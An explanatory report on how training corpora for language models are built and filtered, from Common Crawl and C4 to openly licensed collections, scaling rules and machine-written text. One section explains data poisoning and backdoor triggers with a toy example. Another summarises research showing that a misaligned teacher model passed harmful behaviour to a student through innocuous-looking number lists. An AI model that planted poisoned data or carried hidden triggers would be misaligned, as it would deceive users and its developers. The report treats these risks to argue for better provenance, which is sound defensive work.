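# Curating training data for frontier language models: trusted datasets, web scrapes and the risks of each

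## Web scrapes, curated corpora and what makes text trusted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers run the program over an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and adjust its internal numbers until the predictions improve, rather than writing the rules for those predictions themselves. The corpus therefore shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. In the corpora that developers have documented, most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Curation covers every decision about what enters the corpus: which sources to use, what to filter out, which duplicates to remove and how much weight to give each part.

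Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or a piece of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent with much smaller datasets of sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that base training of the larger model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

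### From a web page to a corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, because he worried that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl has about 18 staff, gets most of its funding from the Elbaz family's foundation and gives its archive away. It was not created for AI. Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and found that for most of its history the typical user was an academic researcher. That has changed, and at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

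A crawler is a program that downloads and stores web pages, then follows their links to find more. Common Crawl's crawler cannot visit every page, so it ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score that rises as fewer links separate a site from the rest of the web. The organisation says its crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. About 35% of the addresses were new to the archive.

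The archive is large but falls far short of the whole web. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, quotes the main crawl engineer calling it "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Crawl settings, such as the number of pages to take from one host, are therefore a first round of curation, and the developers who download the archive take no part in it.

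The next step is text extraction. The crawler stores each page as code, including menus, scripts and cookie notices, and an extraction program tries to keep only the text a visitor would have come to read. Many pages have little such text, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) got at least 500 characters of clean text from only 58% of 194.9 billion page captures across the archive.

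Filtering and deduplication then shrink the collection much further. Ettinger and colleagues published the count at each step for Olmo 3, which started from 104 crawls:

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
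| Selection for the pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

The filters first used a blocklist to remove pages from addresses known for spam or pornography. Simple rules then dropped documents that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, and a small classifier kept only English text. The 84.6% removed at this stage includes good writing in other languages, so it doesn't measure how much of the web is rubbish. To find exact copies, the developers computed a short fingerprint of each text and compared them. For near copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, they measured the overlap between texts and kept the most recently crawled version. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across documents, leaving at least one copy of each.

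The developers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 quality bands using another classifier's scores. They could then drop the lowest bands and repeat the highest; in one example they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that fits all these steps. A utility function *v* assigns each document *x* a number *v(x)*, and a selection mechanism converts that number into a count of copies, where zero drops the document and more than one repeats it. If *v(x)* is the estimated likelihood that *x* is a Wikipedia article, for example, the mechanism might keep every document with *v(x)* > 0.9. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the judgement goes into choosing *v*.

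About one in 80 of the extracted documents reached the pretraining mix, but Common Crawl pages still make up 76.1% of its tokens. Most of the rest comes from academic papers and code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 0.04%.

### From chosen sources to a raw crawl

Corpora differ in how much of the selection people did themselves. For BERT, a 2018 language model, Google's researchers chose two specific sources: English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a set of about 7,000 self-published books.

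When choosing training data for GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI's researchers rejected Common Crawl because so much of its text was unintelligible. They instead gathered about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The upvotes reflected human judgment, but the people who gave them were not vetting a training corpus. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ever larger language models, cites a later investigation that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in the collection and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

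Google made C4, also from 2019, without the human signal, by cleaning a single Common Crawl snapshot with automatic rules. The raw crawl, such as the November 2026 archive, includes spam and error messages, and Baack stresses that developers do not train on it directly. Many corpora combine several of these approaches. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, filtered by a classifier that selected pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. Reddit users' preferences therefore influenced the selection of pages that none of them had seen.

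Every large corpus with public documentation has gone through filters, so the term "uncurated", which people often use for corpora of this kind, is loose. Bender and colleagues use it in the same section in which they describe the filters behind GPT-3 and C4. The term is accurate in that nobody has read the filtered text. One person reading the Olmo 3 mix day and night, at 250 words a minute, would need more than 30,000 years. Programs selected the individual pages using rules that people wrote, and people checked the test scores of the resulting models.

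### Three meanings of "trusted"

A developer who calls a dataset trusted may mean that its origin is known, that its content is good, or that its owners permit the use. A text can easily have one of these properties without the others.

A medical handbook from 1900 can have a named author, a known publisher and an expired copyright but still contain advice that would harm a patient. An anonymous forum post may contain the right fix for a broken printer. A newspaper investigation can be signed and accurate, but the newspaper's terms may forbid its use for training. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the websites behind public corpora, describes a proliferation of such restrictions. A bank statement can be authentic and correct even though its owner never meant it to be public. Ettinger and colleagues tried to remove documents like this from the PDF files they had collected for Olmo 3 by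 asking whether people intend each type of document for public distribution.

BookCorpus shows that hand-picked sources can fail too. Its compilers took the books from Smashwords, a distributor of independent e-books, without the authors' consent and against the site's terms, and the paper that introduced the dataset did not name the site. Open licence labels can also be wrong, because anyone can upload someone else's novel and mark it free to use. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says that the curation of Common Pile may protect against wrongly attributed licences in a way that Common Corpus does not.

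Permission, origin and content each need separate evidence. Evidence of permission comes from licences and terms of use. Evidence of origin comes from provenance, the record of where a document came from, when someone collected it and who could have altered it. A classifier filter that works from the text alone can assess only content, and it does so by measuring how closely the text resembles its training examples. The Olmo 3 quality classifier learned from examples of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations by Reddit users, with ordinary web text as the contrast, so a page scores well when it looks like a helpful answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

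Origin matters most for protecting against deliberately planted text. In this stricter sense, trusted data is text of known origin, from authors or publishers the developer accepts as reliable, so an outsider could not easily have planted it. Wikipedia only partly qualifies because almost any visitor can edit its articles, though its licence is open and most of the articles are sound.

### The early case for collecting less

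Bender and colleagues made the best-known early argument for smaller, better-documented corpora. They argued that a very large scrape is not necessarily diverse or representative. Internet access is uneven, and harassment drives some groups off the big platforms. The sites these groups build for themselves attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to include them, and filters then remove part of what the crawlers do collect.

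Large datasets also create a problem they call documentation debt. An undocumented dataset can grow too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, researchers cannot study the data to correct its faults, and people harmed by a model have no recourse. They recommend that a project include documentation in a dataset's budget and collect only as much text as it can document thoroughly within that budget. They also recommend that curators choose what to include, instead of following the usual practice of scraping everything and removing the worst.

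The argument for scraping the web is that breadth makes models capable. Baack reports that most developers don't rely on hand-picked sources alone because they judge the total too small and too narrow for the performance they want. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks diversity of data as highly as size for knowledge across subjects and for performance on new tasks. Both works cite the same 2020 paper for this, by Gao and colleagues, about a corpus called the Pile that was assembled from many sources. Baack cites it for the benefit of combining several hand-picked sources. A curator could supply that kind of breadth, so the evidence supports scraping less than it may seem to. Matching the volume of the web would be harder, since Olmo 3's pool of web text was about 2,200 times the size of its pool from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

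Convention also plays some part. BigScience, a 2021–2022 research collaboration that aimed to build more open multilingual models, included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

A broad dataset doesn't have to keep the web's own mix of topics. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures of topics, used the results to predict a better mixture, and tested it on models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The new mixture held far more science and software text than the crawl does. It improved prediction on the test tasks by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, a measure of how much information the model still lacks about each byte of the correct text. Prediction got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035 bits per byte. These results are evidence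 for curation, though only for the kind that starts from a scrape.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as documentation. The Olmo 3 developers released their data, their code and a count for every step, along with topics and quality scores that classifiers assigned. An outsider can look up any document in the data. This probably would not satisfy Bender and colleagues, because they wanted curators to think about whose views they were including before they collected anything.

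### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

They were mainly concerned with text that people had written for one another. People can also write text for the crawler, such as poisoned documents, which they plant in the training data to change how the model behaves.

Suppose a prankster posts a batch of recipes online, each different enough to survive deduplication, and each containing the nonsense phrase "seven velvet otters" followed immediately by a verse about pancakes. A crawler collects the pages, the filters let them through, and a developer trains a model on them. If the prank works, the model answers other questions normally but produces a verse about pancakes when a user types "seven velvet otters". The phrase is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is in the input, is called a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered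 tests in which the verse appears. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. For example, pages that falsely credit Finland with inventing the pancake might lead the model to repeat the claim to anyone who asks.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, because testers who don't know the phrase have no reason to type it. Filters might miss it too, because the recipes could be excellent and openly licensed, and a quality classifier might score them highly. Of the three properties, only the recipes' origin would reveal the prankster, and only if someone had recorded who put the pages online.

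## Working out how much text is needed and who can supply it

A developer who used only text of known origin would keep out most pranksters of this kind. Whether the resulting model could still be capable depends on how much text it needs and how much of that trusted sources hold.

### The compute-optimal rule

Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, developers can therefore train a larger model or use more text, but not both. Until 2022 they mostly chose larger models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

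To find a better split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. With the budget fixed, the loss is lowest where adding 1% to *N* would lower it as much as adding 1% to *D*. The fitted exponents α and β are close, so the best *N* and *D* grow at nearly the same rate, and a model twice as large needs about twice as much text. The other two methods gave much the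 same answer.

The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation as Gopher. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. They estimated that GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what it got, and that a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two models that tested the rule directly at large scale.

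Developers now far exceed this ratio, because the rule accounts only for the compute used in training. Producing a token takes roughly 2*N* operations, so a model half the size needs about half the compute to run for as long as people use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives this as the reason for training small models on more text than the rule prescribes. In an extreme case, Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount.

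| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 0.34 billion | 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion | 36 trillion tokens |
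| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 48 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June 2026 | 550 billion | 20 trillion tokens |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | 975 billion | 45 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | August 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion tokens |
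| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | 744 billion | 30 trillion tokens |

The table omits the strongest models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no figures for them. The 2026 models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 20 training tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, but about 650 if only those used for each token are. The training token totals can also include repeated and machine-written text, so they may overstate the amount of distinct human writing used.

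### What trusted sources hold

The largest well-documented English collection of permitted text is the Common Pile (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). It draws on 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, court decisions, patents, wikis, code and old books. Filtering and deduplication reduced it from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens. Common Corpus has about two trillion tokens in many languages, and *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open dataset of its kind. *The German Commons* (2025) provides 154 billion tokens of German text.

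The size of private archives is harder to estimate because licensing deals between publishers and AI developers rarely disclose a token count. The financial data company Bloomberg has disclosed that it trained a model in 2023 on 363 billion tokens from its own data sources and a similar amount of general text. A newspaper's archive would be much smaller. A newspaper that printed 200 articles of 800 words every day for a century would produce about 5.8 billion words, or 7.8 billion tokens, and training Chinchilla would have required 180 such archives.

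The next table divides the number of tokens needed by the number available. It uses two targets, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion and a round 30 trillion, which is typical of large models in 2026.

| Source | Distinct tokens | Passes to reach 1.4 trillion | Passes to reach 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia and its sister sites | 14 billion | 98 | 2,100 |
| Public-domain books in the Common Pile | 34 billion | 41 | 870 |
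| German Commons | 154 billion | 9 | 195 |
| Bloomberg's own sources | 363 billion | 4 | 83 |
| Common Pile, filtered | 460 billion | 3 | 65 |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 0.7 | 15 |

Adding the rows together would count some text twice, because the first two are part of the Common Pile, which overlaps with Common Corpus. For comparison, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* estimates that all of Common Crawl probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens before filtering.

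Much of the permitted text is also not what a developer would choose. Patents make up 36% of the filtered Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and found little relation between a source's size and its quality, so they used only a quarter of the patents and repeated the better sources up to six times. Many of the old books are scans, and the software that converts them to text makes mistakes. *Dynaword* (2025) calls the quality of this conversion in Common Corpus "often questionable", although Langlais and colleagues built tools to correct it. Books old enough to be out of copyright also contain nothing about the modern world.

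Kandpal and colleagues checked licences carefully, and for pages from Common Crawl they reviewed the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. But a licence is not evidence of where text came from. About 43% of the tokens in their training mixture come from sources where almost anyone can contribute: code repositories and their discussion pages, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wikis and public chat logs. Without those sources, about 340 billion distinct tokens would remain, nearly half of them from patents. The supply of text that is trusted in the stricter sense is therefore well below the figures in the table.

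### Repeating a small corpus

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Each full pass through a corpus is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that repetition helps but that each further pass helps less. If *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *r* the number of passes after the first, their fitted formula gives the equivalent amount of fresh text as

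*U* + *U* × *r\** × (1 − e^(−*r*/*r\**)), with *r\** ≈ 15

By this formula, four passes over a corpus are worth about as much as one pass over fresh text 3.7 times its size. This is the basis for the common advice that repeating text for up to four epochs is almost as good as using fresh text. However many passes the model makes, they are never worth more than about 16 times the original text.

Later work suggests that Muennighoff's formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of up to 361 million parameters for one to 16 epochs and compared them with models trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after roughly 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 epochs, which is about five epochs when *D*/*N*, the number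 of tokens per parameter, is 20 and about ten when it is 300. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that allowed the comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass. Muennighoff's formula cannot produce that result because it never gives a repeated token a negative value.

Larger models also tolerate less repetition of a fixed corpus. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Chai and Xiong express the cost, meaning the extra loss compared with the same amount of fresh text, as

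extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte, where *z* = (epochs − 1) × *N*/*U*

For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Common Pile, the penalty for repeating the data over three epochs would be negligible, at about 0.006 bits per byte. Reaching 30 trillion tokens would take 65 epochs and raise the penalty to about 0.23, four times the average gain that the Olmo 3 developers got from a better mixture of topics. The second figure is only a rough guide because the formula comes from models about 200 times smaller, trained for no more than 16 epochs. Still, the results indicate that openly licensed text could supply a model of 2022's size and training length, but not one of 2026's.

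Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats across the whole training run. Repetition also increases the security risk, because if a developer uses a source six times, the model trains on any poisoned document in it six times.

### When human-written text runs short

The web also holds a finite amount of text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The largest training total disclosed so far, Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens, is about a sixth of the central estimate and about half of the low one.

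*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that web text grows roughly linearly while the computing power for training grows exponentially, and that non-English text, good code, and text on mathematics and medicine are already scarce. Access is also narrowing. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4.

About half of the openly licensed text in the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply has roughly doubled in about five years. But over a similar period, the largest disclosed training totals grew more than a hundredfold, from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion.

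### Models trained only on permitted text

Kandpal and colleagues used the Common Pile to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared the Comma models with others of the same size and token count whose developers used web text without regard to licence. The table gives the average over 11 tests, then the scores on three of them. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model gets credit if any of its ten attempts at a problem works. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

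| Model | Tokens | Average | MMLU | HumanEval | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 76.2 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 45.2 | 23.1 | 75.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 72.6 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 76.2 |
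| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 74.1 |

On average the Comma models match their competitors. They do well on code and academic knowledge, which are plentiful in the Common Pile, but score roughly 10 to 14 points below the others in the table on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues think this is probably because their sources contain few personal blogs, tutorials, or texts about hobbies and sports. People seldom put an open licence on that kind of writing, so a larger collection built by the same rules would probably have the same gap. The two-trillion-token model did well even though its developers repeated the first model's mixture, training on some sources up to 16 times.

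The competitors date from 2023 and 2024, however, and developers have since become much better at filtering web text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, training identical models on nine datasets with the same recipe. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 57% accuracy over 11 tests with FineWeb-Edu (a selection of educational web pages), 50% with the Comma training data and 47% with the English part of Common Corpus. The last two, which are openly licensed, trailed every conventional dataset at all four model sizes. The seven-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and Comma is large, since more than tripling the number of FineWeb-Edu tokens, to a trillion, raised its score by only three points.

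Developers who limit themselves to permitted text also have to settle for shorter training runs. Kandpal and colleagues include Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for reference, and it averages 71.3 on their tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as in the longer Comma run. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the sources from that of the extra computing power, but it gives an idea of how far models trained on openly licensed text are from ordinary 2025 practice.

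The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL took a middle course with Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of public text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. An opt-out rule keeps most of the web's text, but it doesn't protect against someone who plants text for crawlers to collect.

### Text written by models

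The third source of text, after the open web and trusted collections, is other language models. In one method, a model rewrites existing pages. Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a model restate pages from C4 in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. A new model trained on both the originals and the rewrites learned about three times as fast as one trained on the originals alone. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines 4.4 trillion tokens of web text with 1.9 trillion of machine-written text, much of it rewritten web pages. Its high-quality portion gave the best results of the nine datasets that Nezhurina and colleagues compared, although their test doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the rewriting.

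Machine-written text can also make up for a shortage of permitted human text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined openly licensed and government text with many machine-written exercises in mathematics, coding and reasoning to make a 211-billion-token dataset. The paper reported that models with 1.7 billion parameters performed better when trained on this dataset than on FineWeb-Edu. In the later comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, it scored slightly lower than FineWeb-Edu, 56% to 57%.

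That near-tie depends on two of the 11 tests. MixtureVitae scored 39% to FineWeb-Edu's 26% on MMLU, and 49% to 21% on a test of common-sense questions. Nezhurina and colleagues consider both tests sensitive to training on text that resembles instructions and exam questions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%. The exercises seem to have done more to teach the model to answer exam questions than to replace the everyday writing that permitted sources lack. MixtureVitae also ranked eighth of the nine datasets with the smallest models but fourth with the largest, so a developer who tested it only on a small model would have rejected it.

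Machine-written text makes permission and origin harder to establish. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it because nobody has settled whether a developer may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A page rewritten by a model also has two origins, the model and the person who posted the original, and the rewriting may or may not remove whatever that person planted.

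A better-known worry is model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a small model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts and phrasings disappear first, because once they are missing from one generation's output, no later generation can learn them. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

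The main objection is that no developer has a reason to throw the original text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They worked out both cases exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If *e* is the error after one round of training on real data, then replacing the data gives an error of *n* × *e* after *n* rounds, which grows without limit. Adding each new batch to the old ones gives

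*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.65 × *e*, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the one before. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion, but uses "collapse" to mean something milder. In its mathematical models, if even a small fixed share of the text is machine-written, adding more data can eventually stop improving performance. Together, these findings make a breakdown unlikely for a developer who keeps the human-written originals and adds selected machine-written text. It is less certain whether the additions keep helping at larger scales. The findings also mean older web crawls will remain valuable, because they date from before language models wrote much of the web.

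A model can also pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what remained. The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before training.

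The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained another teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output before training a student on it. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

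The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. The teacher is the original model with its parameters shifted slightly. If the student starts from the same original parameters, a small step of training to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's and generally moves them closer. This doesn't happen when the student starts from different parameters.

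The risk therefore looks greatest in post-training, where developers often train a model on the output of a closely related model. Pretraining usually starts from new random parameters, which should give much more protection. A content filter would find nothing to remove in a list of numbers, so a developer who wants to avoid this kind of transmission needs a record of which model wrote each document and which base model that model came from.

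## Cleaning a web crawl: C4 and the filters that followed

Trusted sources hold too little text to train a large model, so most developers start from a web crawl and clean it. In an influential early attempt in 2019, Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, to train a family of models called T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) published the cleaning rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, so other researchers could test them one at a time.

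### The rules

Raffel and colleagues started from Common Crawl's snapshot of April 2019 and used the archive's own plain-text version of each page. Most of this text was menus, error messages, gibberish and repetition. They cut it down with these rules:

1. A program called langdetect estimates the probability that a page is in English, and only pages that reach 0.99 stay.
2. Only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark stay.
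3. A line needs at least three words, and a page needs at least five sentences.
4. Any page with a curly bracket goes, because "{" is common in program code and rare in prose.
5. Any line with the word "Javascript" goes, because it is usually a warning to switch JavaScript on. Any page with "lorem ipsum", the start of a standard dummy text, goes too.
6. Any page goes if it contains a single word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
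7. If the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the dataset, only one copy stays.

Rules 2 to 7 cut the English pages from 6.1 terabytes to 745 gigabytes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), who audited the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 1.1 billion pages before these rules and 365 million after. A third of the pages remained, but only a ninth of the tokens, 156 billion out of 1.4 trillion.

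Suppose an allotment society puts a recipe for rhubarb cordial online. The table follows its page through the rules.

| Line on the page | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home · Recipes · Shop | Dropped | No closing punctuation |
| Rhubarb cordial for beginners | Dropped | No closing punctuation |
| 800 g rhubarb, 400 g sugar, 1 lemon | Dropped | No closing punctuation |
| Cut off the leaves, which are poisonous | Dropped | The writer forgot the full stop |
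| Simmer the stalks with the sugar for ten minutes. | Kept | |
| Strain it. | Dropped | Only two words |
| Pour the cordial into clean bottles while it is hot. | Kept | |
| Please enable Javascript to see the photographs. | Dropped | Contains "Javascript" |
| One glass a day cures gout and baldness. | Kept | |
| Best cordial cheap cordial buy cordial online today! | Kept | |
| Everyone at the allotment society loves it! | Kept | |

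The rules correctly remove the menu and the JavaScript warning. They also remove the title, the ingredients, one step of the method and the warning about the leaves, but keep the false medical claim and the advertisement. Five sentences are left, the minimum for the page to be kept.

The filters would have removed the whole page if a reader's comment had included the smiley :-{, because it contains a curly bracket. They would also have removed it if it had included a note on how to tell the sex of young hens, because "sex" is on the blocklist. If the society ends every page with the same three sentences about its Sunday meetings, the filters delete those sentences from all but one page.

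### What the rules gained

The rules are crude, but they helped. Raffel and colleagues trained identical models on C4 and on the unfiltered English text. The model trained on C4 scored 83.3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 71.4 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 81.5 and 68.0. Among the six datasets they compared, the unfiltered text ranked last on six of seven measures and second to last on the other.

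Smaller, more selective collections did about as well as C4. Raffel and colleagues applied C4's rules to 12 months of crawls and kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The resulting 17 gigabytes of text beat C4 on four of the seven measures and fell slightly behind on the three translation tests. Wikipedia combined with self-published books scored 73.2 on SuperGLUE, but nearly all of its advantage over C4 came from one reading test that draws heavily on fiction. These runs used only 34 billion tokens, about eight times the size of the smallest dataset, so they barely exposed the main weakness of small collections, which is that long training runs use up all their text.

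In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), of the AI company Hugging Face, describe how they tested C4's rules separately while building a 15-trillion-token corpus. They applied the rules to the same April 2019 snapshot and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on each version. The line-ending rule gave the biggest single gain on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, but removed about 30% of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule helped a little and removed 2.8%. The rules on "Javascript", "lorem ipsum" and cookie notices each removed less than 0.5%. Applying every rule except the line-ending one gave better results than the line-ending rule alone and removed only about 7% of tokens, so Penedo and colleagues left the line-ending rule out.

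For a replacement, they looked for properties of whole pages. They computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse set of web pages, found 16 that separated the two, and trained models to test each one. They chose three, which drop a page if

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

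Together these filters removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about one percentage point. Seven of the rhubarb page's 11 lines end in punctuation, so the page would pass the first filter and keep both its warning about the leaves and its claimed cure for baldness.

### What the audit found inside

Google released the program that builds C4 but not the finished corpus, and running the program cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran it, put the result online and examined where the text came from, what it contained and what the filtering rules had removed.

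The largest source of tokens was Google's patent site, and another patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, newspapers such as the *New York Times*, and scientific publishers also ranked high. US military websites supplied about 34 million tokens. In a sample of pages, just over half were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. A page's hosting location is only a rough guide to where its author lives, because many sites rent space in foreign data centres, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

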